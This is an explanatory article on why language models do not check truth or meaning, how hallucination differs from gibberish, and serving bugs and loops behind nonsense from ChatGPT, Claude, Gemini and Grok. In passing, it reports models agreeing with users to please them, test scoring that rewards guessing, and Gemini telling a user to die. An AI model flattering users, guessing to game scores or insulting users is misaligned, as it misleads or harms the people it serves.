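# Why language models cannot verify truth or meaning, and how that differs from hallucination

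## How a language model writes an answer, and what it does not check

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all built on such programs. To answer a question, the model scores the possible next pieces, the system picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers set the model's internal numbers by running it over enormous amounts of human writing. The resulting prose usually reads as though someone who knew the subject wrote it, and it is often correct. But whether the answer is right or wrong, no step in the basic procedure checks that a sentence is true or that it means what the person asking needed it to mean. People often confuse this lack of checking with "hallucination", the usual name for fluent output that is false.

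### From question to answer

The pieces are called tokens, and each may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives a rough rule for English of three quarters of a word per token, so 1,000 words come to about 1,300 tokens. Software splits the question into tokens before the model processes it, and the splits may not fall where a reader would put them. For example, "DEEPSEEK" may become D, EEP, SEE and K. The word contains one D, but when asked to count them, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper names tokens as one obstacle, because the model receives chunks of text without the letters inside them spelled out.

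The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is". The numbers in the table are invented. For simplicity, each city is a single token and only three cities are possible.

| Next token | Model's probability | After temperature 0.5 | After temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
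| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The next step, sampling, picks a token. If the system uses the model's probabilities unchanged, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects Canberra for a number below 0.7, Sydney for one from 0.7 to 0.9, and Melbourne for anything higher. A draw of 0.34 produces "The capital of Australia is Canberra", while a draw of 0.81 produces "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The system then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. After a draw of 0.81, the text already names Sydney as the capital, so a sentence about the harbour becomes a likely continuation.

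Over a thousand runs, about 700 answers would be true and 300 false, and all would come from the same table by the same kind of draw. Nothing marks the run with 0.81 as having given a false answer.

The last two columns show the effect of a setting called temperature, or T. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low values favour the most probable candidate, and high values give the others more of a chance. Sharpton and colleagues describe low values as suited to factual work, which is reasonable advice, but a low temperature does not check whether an answer is true. If training had led this model to give Sydney a probability of 0.7, turning the temperature down would produce Sydney nearly every time.

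Real models do far better on this question than the toy model. Country capitals appear often in their training text, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get them wrong; errors are more likely with facts that appear once or never, such as a private person's birthday. A fault in the software or hardware that carries out sampling can also produce gibberish, even when the probabilities are usable.

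### What training rewards

The 0.7 comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which the model processes existing text and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. In the toy case, if a training sentence continues with "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If a training sentence mistakenly continues with "Sydney", the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the adjustment then raises the probability of "Sydney". The algorithm calculates the penalty from the text as written, without checking whether it is true.

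OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining doesn't label statements "true" or "false" and supplies only examples of fluent language. Any truth in those examples comes from the people who wrote them. Most people who wrote about the capital of Australia, for instance, named it correctly.

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language itself, rather than to writing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. They prove that certain errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes.

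After pretraining, developers train the model further so that it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shifts the model toward the kinds of answer that people rated highly. Raters can mark false answers down, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But ratings also reward qualities other than accuracy, and Sharpton and colleagues trace models' tendency to agree with users to this stage. The ratings of earlier answers shape the model's probabilities, but nobody rates the new answer that a user receives.

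The way models are tested also encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that developers who choose models by their scores end up favouring models that guess.

### Checking truth and checking meaning

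Verifying a statement means comparing it with something independent of the process that produced it, and letting the result decide whether the statement stands. For example, a writer who doubts that Sydney is the capital of Australia can check an atlas, which is an independent source. If the writer finds "Canberra" there and prints "Sydney" anyway, they haven't verified the statement, because the result didn't affect what they printed.

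A language model's probabilities are linked to truth, and a developer can use them to sort valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues build their theory on this link. They turn any language model into a classifier by counting a text as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and as an error otherwise. The worse this classifier sorts, the more errors the model must produce when it writes. But the classifier is not an independent check, because it relies on the model's own probabilities and goes wrong where they are wrong.

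Checking truth means asking whether a statement is correct, while checking meaning means asking whether the text says anything at all and whether that is what the writer or the asker intended. In February 2024, ChatGPT began sending some users strings of nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes one that begins "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". This text fails the check for meaning, and it can't be checked for truth because it makes no claim to look up.

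A user's intention is harder to test. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Every sentence of the answer may be true, and nobody could find the fault by comparing the question and the answer, because the user never wrote down which kind of phone they meant.

Fabrication is fluent, specific content that is false or has no basis. Incoherent output, or gibberish, is text that expresses no readable statement, such as unrelated words, stray characters, or a phrase that repeats endlessly. Kalai and colleagues also separate the two in their 2025 theory. They divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and leave out nonsense because the best models rarely produce it. They then show that their main theorem still holds if nonsense is added as a third category.

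Fabrication and gibberish are outcomes, things that happen to some answers. The missing check is a condition of every answer a bare model writes. Here are four possible replies to the question about Australia's capital, again invented:

| Reply | Readable? | True? | Name for it | Did the model verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra." | Yes | Yes | Correct answer | No |
| "The capital is Sydney." | Yes | No | Fabrication | No |
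| "Capital the of is is grasp the" | No | Nothing to test | Gibberish | No |
| "I don't know." | Yes | Makes no claim about Australia | Abstention | No |

A model that gave the reply in the "I don't know" row to every question would never fabricate, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it would never verify anything either. Abstaining reduces fabrications without adding a check. OpenAI can therefore fairly maintain that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, even if models do not check what they write.

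Unchecked output can still be reliable. The political theorist Andrew Routledge defends this point against harsher critics in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), where he compares a language model to a compass, which helps people find geographic north by responding to the Earth's magnetic field, although it doesn't detect geographic north itself. Similarly, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. The comparison seems right, and it explains much of why these systems are useful. It also illustrates a risk, because a compass next to a lump of iron points the wrong way but looks the same as before, and the walker learns of the error from a map or a landmark.

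### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Researchers have never agreed on what "hallucination" covers. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) reviewed the definitions in the literature and found no consistent one. OpenAI uses the word for plausible but false statements, and *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* requires the output to look fluent and coherent, so both definitions exclude gibberish. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) also includes "nonsensical" content, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes output that is irrelevant or makes no factual sense. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses both senses in one paragraph, first defining a hallucination as syntactically sound text that is factually incorrect, then referring to text that is "factually incorrect or nonsensical".

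Another definition, based on grounding, counts anything without support in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination. A lucky guess would then be a hallucination even though it is true.

Press coverage further blurs the distinction between hallucination and nonsense. Popular Science presented the nonsense ChatGPT produced in February 2024 as an extreme case of its trouble with facts, and discussed hallucinations under a heading about its earlier odd outputs. A reader who hears that a chatbot "hallucinated" cannot tell whether it produced a false date or a paragraph of nonsense. The narrow sense of the word is more useful because anyone can spot nonsense, but checking the date requires an outside source.

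Other critics want to drop the word "hallucination" because it suggests a mind that perceives. The philosophers Joe Slater, James Humphries and Michael Townsen Hicks argue this in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They write that when Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, a faculty that normally connects him to the world has misfired. A chatbot has no such faculty, and the same process, working normally, produces both its true and its false sentences. They also worry that talk of hallucinating machines shifts blame away from the people who build and use them.

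Some prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) explains that confabulation is the medical term for false memories that a patient produces without trying to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) gives three reasons to use the term: it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it does not suggest malice, as "fabrication" can. The same paper acknowledges that "confabulation", like "hallucination", is an analogy from psychiatry that treats a program as a person.

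Slater, Humphries and Hicks propose the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines by the speaker's indifference to whether a statement is true. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) uses the same term because "there is no algorithm for truth" in how a model generates text. The term's weakness is that it implies a motive. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt allows that bullshit "need not be false" but holds that the bullshitter always tries to deceive others about what he is up to. It is hard to see what a program is up to in that sense. Routledge argues that the concept collapses without an ulterior motive, since an actor rehearsing lines is indifferent to their truth but is not bullshitting, and in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) goes further and calls the critique incoherent in its broader aims.

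Routledge has the stronger argument about motive, but the critics' term, "bullshit", captures something that "hallucination" and "confabulation" miss. Those two words name bad output. Slater, Humphries and Hicks apply "bullshit" to how a chatbot produces all its output, and say in Scientific American that the term fits even when what the chatbot says is true. Much of the disagreement arises because people are using these terms to describe different things.

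### What reasoning and tools add

So far this section has described a model without tools, which most people no longer use. Sharpton and colleagues assume that an assistant can normally search the web, read documents and run code. A search can put a page about Canberra into the model's input, and running a program can show that a sum was wrong. These tools provide the independent sources that verification requires, but it is less certain that the model will use them correctly. It may misread the page, or write code that runs without errors but computes the wrong thing. Sharpton and colleagues describe this as "relocating the verification problem rather than dissolving it".

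Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a less clear case. DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts letters where DeepSeek-V3 failed. In the example that Kalai and colleagues give, it spells out the word, checks each letter and counts one D. The model generates these steps through the same loop of probabilities and sampling as the rest of its text, so they are not an independent check. But they put the separate letters in the text, where the next prediction can use them, and that was enough to correct the count.

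A proof checker comes closest to the definition. It is a separate program that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical argument by fixed rules, so fluent prose has no effect on it. But it can only check arguments written in a formal language, and it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

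## Gibberish with a published cause: ChatGPT in 2024 and Claude in 2025

For one night in February 2024, ChatGPT answered ordinary questions with nonsense. In August and September 2025, some Claude users got answers containing stray Thai characters, or code with obvious syntax errors. OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly traced the errors to the software that runs the trained model.

### What ChatGPT's users saw

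Many of the bad answers started normally and then became incoherent. Popular Science describes one that recommended a jazz album and then repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. A user who asked for a fun fact about the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, read about "heroes with laugh lines". Other answers switched between Spanish and Latin or used words that do not exist. Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) reprinted a reply from Ars Technica in which ChatGPT, asked what a computer is, called it "a mouse of science". 404 Media quotes another that reads "The 12th to the degree and the pool to the land".

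Much of this text still resembles English, with articles and prepositions roughly where they belong. A commenter on Language Log gave an apt description of the output, comparing it to Wernicke's aphasia, a disorder in which a person's speech stays fluent and mostly grammatical but stops making sense.

OpenAI posted its first notice at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 20 February, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*, and ChatGPT was working normally again the next morning. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the problem to a bug introduced by a change meant to improve the user experience. OpenAI wrote that a model's "language" consists of numbers that map to tokens, and that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" because "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". Inference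 means running a trained model, and a kernel is a small program that does one piece of the arithmetic on a graphics processor, or GPU.

"Slightly" is a little misleading. The number that stands for a token is its position in a list, and neighbours in the list may be unrelated. If "Canberra" were number 31,200, number 31,201 might be a bracket or half of a German word. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous, though, and the company may have meant that the probabilities were slightly wrong. It did not say which calculation failed or how many people the bug affected. Commenters on Language Log guessed that the cause was rounding errors, or division by the wrong quantity after the number of GPUs changed, but nothing OpenAI has published settles the matter.

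### Keeping unlikely tokens out

Most systems filter the model's probabilities before drawing a token, because even a model that works properly gives some probability to tokens that make no sense. Suppose 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a one-in-five-million chance of being drawn. Together they hold 1% of the probability, so a 100-token answer drawn without the filter would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

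Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, named this the "unreliable tail". They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue a news story about unicorns with no filter, and one line of the result reads "They say, 'Lunch, marge.'" GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, but developers still use the filters of that period.

Top-k selection keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p selection adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, p, then discards the rest and rescales in the same way. In the earlier example, where Canberra had 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, top-k with k set to 2 removes Melbourne and raises Canberra to 0.78. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 does the same, while a threshold of 0.95 keeps all three cities.

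Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because no single k suits every position in a text. Hundreds of words could follow "She bought a", and a small k excludes most of them. Very few fit after "The capital of Australia", so a large k admits unsuitable words, and rescaling then raises their probabilities.

Neither filter checks whether an answer is true, and lowering the temperature doesn't either. Both filters also depend on the system ranking the tokens correctly, which some of Anthropic's servers failed to do in 2025.

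### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Users began to complain of poor answers in early August 2025, and by the end of the month the complaints were frequent enough that Anthropic investigated. It found three separate bugs, which the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail.

The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer input limit, one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem far worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. After one request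 went to the wrong kind of server, follow-ups tended to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, though the fix took longer to reach every platform.

On 25 August a faulty configuration reached the TPU servers and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might see the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the reply, and programmers saw obvious syntax errors in their code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic does not say what share of requests it affected. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison calculates that it lasted 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1. He also quotes an early notice in which Anthropic warned of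 "lower intelligence" and malformed responses. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test would catch Thai in an English answer, but not a false statement in ordinary English, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

The remaining bug could remove the most probable token from consideration. Its history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped that token at temperature zero, the setting at which the system should always pick it. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision.

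Computers store fractions in a fixed number of binary digits. Claude's probabilities were computed in a 16-bit format, which holds two or three significant decimal digits. To speed things up, the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) had moved some of the operations to a 32-bit format, which holds about seven. In a simplified example, one operation finds that the highest probability is 0.4012, and another keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least that high. If the stored probabilities are in 16 bits, 0.4012 becomes 0.4004, so the top token is dropped. Anthropic's code is more complicated, but there too, operations that should have identified the same top token did not.

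In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed the mismatch and removed the old workaround, which seemed no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding another bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the servers used an approximate version of top-k, which is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it returned completely wrong results and could drop the top token. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5, thought it likely for Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. It has since switched to an exact top-k and accepted a small loss of speed.

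### When the most probable token goes missing

Anthropic published no example of an answer damaged by the dropped-token bug, so this one is invented. The model has written "The capital of Australia", and five tokens could come next.

| Next token | Model's probability | After a working top-p filter (p = 0.99) | After the system loses "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.970 | 0.979 | gone |
| was | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.40 |
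| has | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| and | 0.006 | removed | 0.20 |
| grasp | 0.003 | removed | 0.10 |

A working filter adds up the probabilities from the highest down, reaches 0.991 at "has" and discards the other two tokens. If "is" goes missing before the filter runs, the remaining four tokens total only 0.03, and rescaling multiplies each probability by about 33. The filter now keeps all four, because it takes all of them to reach 0.99, and "grasp", which a working filter would discard, has a one in ten chance of being chosen.

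Suppose the model draws "has". Its next probabilities are still sound for a text that reads "The capital of Australia has". The most likely next token may be "been", and the sentence can still end up naming Canberra. If the fault recurs and removes "been", the model may draw "a", and the sentence will probably go on to mention a lake or a population figure. Drawing "grasp" is worse because hardly anything in the training text continues from "The capital of Australia grasp". No candidate stands out, so the probability spreads over many poor ones and another odd token becomes likely. Holtzman and colleagues saw this in GPT-2's unfiltered text, where each unlikely token made it harder for the model to return to normal prose.

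The same fault can also produce a fabrication. Suppose the system writes the first four words and "is" correctly, then drops "Canberra" from the earlier table. Sydney's share rises to two thirds and Melbourne's to one third, so every possible answer is readable but false, even though the model gave Canberra the highest probability.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's earlier mistakes lead to later ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as the words came up one by one. They then altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and bigger models were no less susceptible. Reasoning models were largely unaffected. Wrong sums in otherwise tidy text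 are very different from stray Thai, but in both cases the next prediction depends on the text so far.

Sometimes a model continues to write sensibly after a fault has altered its output. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a bug in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, in a step that restricts which tokens the system may pick. The bug made answers switch language partway through in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In the published example, an English explanation of some code switches to Korean for its last sentence, which gives sensible advice about how to change the code. The whole answer is meaningful, though the last sentence is useless to someone who reads only English.

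### The same model before and after

There is good evidence that what Claude had learned was intact throughout. Anthropic ended the faults by correcting or withdrawing software, without retraining the model. The approximate top-k bug also depended on conditions that would not affect a defect in the learned model. The code that isolated it gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs, and the bug came and went depending on which operations had run just before it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

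The main evidence that a faulty kernel caused ChatGPT's gibberish is OpenAI's own account. The quick recovery supports that account, since a company can replace a kernel overnight but can't retrain a large model that quickly.

In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified faults of this kind, using 929 bugs that developers had reported in five widely used open-source programs for running language models. Most bugs crashed the program, but 102 left it running and producing bad text. Of these, 37 produced masses of garbled characters, 20 produced meaningless prose and 13 repeated a single string endlessly, in one case the letter "e". The rest produced answers of the wrong length, or answers that differed between setups when they should have matched. These counts of bug reports don't measure how often ordinary users see gibberish, but they show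 that garbled text, meaningless prose and endless repetition can all come from outside the trained model.

Hardware errors can also corrupt a model's output. Heat, radiation or a defective part can flip a single binary digit in a chip's memory or during a calculation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that one such flip can spread through the computation and change the answer with no visible warning, and *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that random flips can trigger hallucinations. If the flip changes one of the model's learned numbers, the copy in that machine's memory differs slightly from the model the developer trained, though the file on disk is unchanged.

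### Worse answers that still read well

A reader would notice the Thai greeting at once, but the routing error was harder to detect. Anthropic calls the misrouted answers "degraded" and doesn't mention stray characters or broken syntax in them, so presumably they read normally and were just worse. Someone who received a weak answer couldn't tell whether it came from a routing error or from the normal variation in quality. At first Anthropic couldn't tell either, because the early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for very long inputs did worse on short ones.

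In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the product built around the model, and adds that the servers running the model were unaffected. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, highlights a change of 26 March that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model was working from a text with pieces missing and Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive".

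Anthropic's tests in 2025 missed the degradation, and the company says one reason is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a test scores only the final answer, a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it still passes. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy tests and failed to connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's change in traffic. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

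The claim about recovery is plausible, although Anthropic gives no figures for it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted a wrong step in the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on questions it had originally answered correctly. When made to continue from there, it still reached the right answer about 72% of the time. Only 4% of the continuations went wrong on school arithmetic, against 41% on a set of hard reasoning problems. In many of the recoveries, the model continued as though the bad step were not there. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports much worse recovery in small models. With errors planted in their reasoning, success rates fell by an average of 78.1% for models under 30 billion parameters (learned numbers) and by 41.7% for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1, which did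 far better. Recovery evidently depends heavily on the model, the task and the kind of error, so a test of easy questions is a poor way to detect a serving fault.

A more direct approach is to rerun the computation. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed a finished answer to a trusted copy of the model and give the copy the same random numbers as the original. A token scores zero if the copy would have picked it too; otherwise its score rises with how strongly the copy favours its own pick. They average the scores over many tokens and look for more disagreement than rounding can explain, since chips round differently depending on the order in which they add numbers. In one test they cite, a model set to always pick its most probable token gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs.

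To test the method, they simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the leading candidates, ignoring the model's probabilities. A single short answer would rarely have been enough to detect it. With the smaller of two models, they needed at most a few thousand tokens. With the larger one, they could not use their standard score to distinguish the mildest version of the bug from harmless differences between machines, so they needed a score that gave more weight to rare, large deviations.

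Karvonen and colleagues call this verification, but it checks only that the provider ran the model properly, by comparing its output with that of a separate, trusted copy. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.2 and a fair draw selects Sydney, the trusted copy will also pick Sydney, and the answer will pass.

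## Gibberish without a published cause: Gemini and Grok

In early June 2024, Google's assistant Gemini answered some questions with long blocks of repeated words. In August 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, sent some users strings of unrelated words. OpenAI and Anthropic have published causes for their assistants' gibberish, but Google and Musk's company have not. The only explanation of Grok's gibberish came from the Grok account on the social network X, and several outlets reported it as a company statement.

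### Gemini's walls of text

*Gemini starts spouting nonsense on the web and Android*, by Diaz for Android Central, collects users' reports. One screenshot shows a reply that mixes pieces of code and characters from other languages with a long run of repeated words. A user who asked what zero would look like as a Roman numeral got another block of useless words and symbols. Someone else asked about satellite television channels and got "Not Cauchy, Cauchy, Cauchy". In mathematics, a Cauchy sequence is a list of numbers whose terms get ever closer together.

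Diaz writes that Google's head of search, Liz Reid, commented "last week" on the search summaries that recommended glue on pizza. Google published Reid's comments on 30 May 2024, so the article dates from the first days of June.

The problem was not widespread, and asking again or refreshing the page usually fixed it. Retrying may have worked because the model samples its tokens again, which can avoid an unlucky choice that derailed the first answer. The second request may also have gone to a different server, which would help if the first one was faulty. Google appears never to have given a cause.

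### Two other episodes called nonsense

PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* describes a November 2024 exchange in which a user asked Gemini several homework questions and got back a message that called them a stain on the universe and told them to die. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. But the message was grammatical and its meaning was clear, which is why it was alarming. It wasn't a fabrication either, since an insult contains almost nothing that anyone could look up. Google presumably meant that nothing in the conversation called for such a reply.

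PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the other episode, using the log of a user who had left Gemini to fix a compiler unattended. After its first attempt, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool". Its comments grew steadily more despondent over more than 20 further attempts. In its final report, Gemini called itself a disgrace to a long list of things, from its profession to all possible and impossible universes, and then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

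On 7 August 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025). TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* notes that Google gave no further details, and PC Gamer found no follow-up from Kilpatrick. "Looping bug" describes a symptom whose cause could have been in the model, the sampling settings or the software that passed each failed attempt back to the model.

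Engadget cites a commenter who guessed that Gemini had learned the tone from programmers who berate themselves online. The Register suggested that it came from despondent fictional robots, such as Marvin the Paranoid Android. Either theory might explain the wording, but neither explains why Gemini repeated the same sentence 86 times.

The log seems to contain two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, Gemini tried a repair, the test failed, and Gemini wrote a gloomy comment in the log, which it read before its next try. These comments are all readable, and most differ. The inner loop is the run of 86 identical sentences at the end. The sentence makes sense, but repeating it adds nothing, so the ending counts as gibberish. Only the June 2024 answers were incoherent from one word to the next.

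### How repetition feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues, who proposed top-p selection, measured the inner kind of loop in GPT-2 in 2019. They gave the model text that repeated a phrase such as "I don't know" and found that the probability of another copy rose with every repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including ones made of random words.

Some of this repetition comes from human writing, which is full of refrains, lists and recurring names. If a text has already repeated a line several times, another repetition is a reasonable prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a component that contributes to the effect. It searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If the text contains "a disgrace" once, the component makes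 "disgrace" more likely the next time "a" appears. After ten copies, ten earlier occurrences support the same prediction.

The next table follows 10,000 answers that have just produced a sentence for the first time. The probabilities are invented.

| Copies so far | Chance that the next sentence is another copy | Answers that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1,000 |
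| 3 | 0.60 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 180 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 144 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 137 |

Most answers stop repeating early, but nearly half of the 300 that reach a third copy go on to a sixth. If the chance of another copy then stays at 0.99, about half of those will still be repeating after 69 more copies. If the chance had stayed at 0.10 throughout, only one answer in 100,000 would have reached six copies.

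By the same arithmetic, Gemini would have needed to give each new "I am a disgrace" a probability of about 0.992 to have an even chance of getting from the first copy to the 86th. The phrase and its full stop take roughly five tokens, so each token would have needed a probability of about 0.998, which is higher than the model gives most facts.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found the same rise for whole sentences, and the effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. Xu and colleagues also trained a model on artificially repetitive text, with a penalty for continuing the pattern, and the model then repeated itself less.

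Newer models that write out long reasoning still get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested open reasoning models and found that looping was common at low temperatures. Larger models tended to loop less. Small models trained on a larger model's output looped often, even where the larger model rarely did, which suggests that imperfect learning is a main cause. The researchers used an artificial puzzle to show one way this can happen. If the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a circular step is easy, the model puts too much probability on the circular step and gets stuck. Gemini's debugging log looks similar, since fixing the compiler was hard and writing another apology was easy, but nobody outside Google can test whether the cause was the same.

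A low temperature makes a loop harder to leave. Suppose repeating the text again has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4. At temperature 0.5, the probability of repeating rises to 0.69, and at temperature zero the system repeats every time. Raising the temperature helps the model leave the loop. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap because the model still hasn't learned the step it needs, and its reasoning stays much longer than necessary.

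Users still run into loops in Gemini. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Entropy Collapse, Infinite Loops & Counting Failures*, one participant describes just under 50 tests. In Chinese, the tester quickly produced two infinite loops. In Japanese, Gemini listed near-identical items, and about 10% of the time it wrote unreadable characters. English was mostly stable, with overlong or meaningless text in about 15% of tests. These samples are very small. If the tester divided the tests evenly among the three languages, 15% is two or three answers.

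### Other possible causes

A loop could explain "Cauchy, Cauchy, Cauchy", but it doesn't as easily explain the code and foreign characters in other Gemini answers from the same week.

One possible cause is a token that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Developers often build the list of tokens from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that was common in the first, such as a prolific forum user's name, may be almost absent from the second. Training then barely adjusts the model's numbers for that token, and the model may respond to it erratically. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found such tokens in many widely used models.

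A high temperature can also produce word salad. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.9, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens have 0.00001 each. At temperature 2, the system takes the square root of every probability, which gives about 0.95 for the sensible token and 0.0032 for each of the others. After rescaling, the sensible token's probability falls to about 0.03 because there are so many others. Running a filter such as top-p before the temperature step would prevent this.

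Serving faults like those OpenAI and Anthropic traced can also cause gibberish. Nobody can tell from a screenshot alone which of these causes produced a given answer, and screenshots are nearly all the public evidence for Gemini's gibberish in June 2024.

### Grok's word salad

On Wednesday 19 August 2026, users of Grok Lite, a web version of the chatbot, began to get nonsense. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes one user who asked for a PDF and received several paragraphs that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another user typed a single word and got a reply that included "to your horse choose batch". Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* adds that one user's source links led to websites about reinforcement learning research. TechCrunch, which first reported the problem, could not reproduce it.

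Grok's output is more broken than ChatGPT's gibberish of 2024, which still had articles and prepositions roughly in place. Most of the words in Grok's output are very common, such as "and", "your", "for" and "two", whereas a uniformly random draw from a modern token list would give mostly fragments of words and pieces of other languages. It looks more as if the system chose words by how common they are in English and ignored the text before them. This is a guess based on a few fragments that users picked out, and several different faults could have this effect.

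On Thursday, the Grok account on X answered one user's complaint. It apologised for the gibberish and called the "pure word salad" a "rare temporary generation glitch". It also wrote that the official status page showed all Grok services running with no incidents, and advised the user to start a new chat or regenerate the answer.

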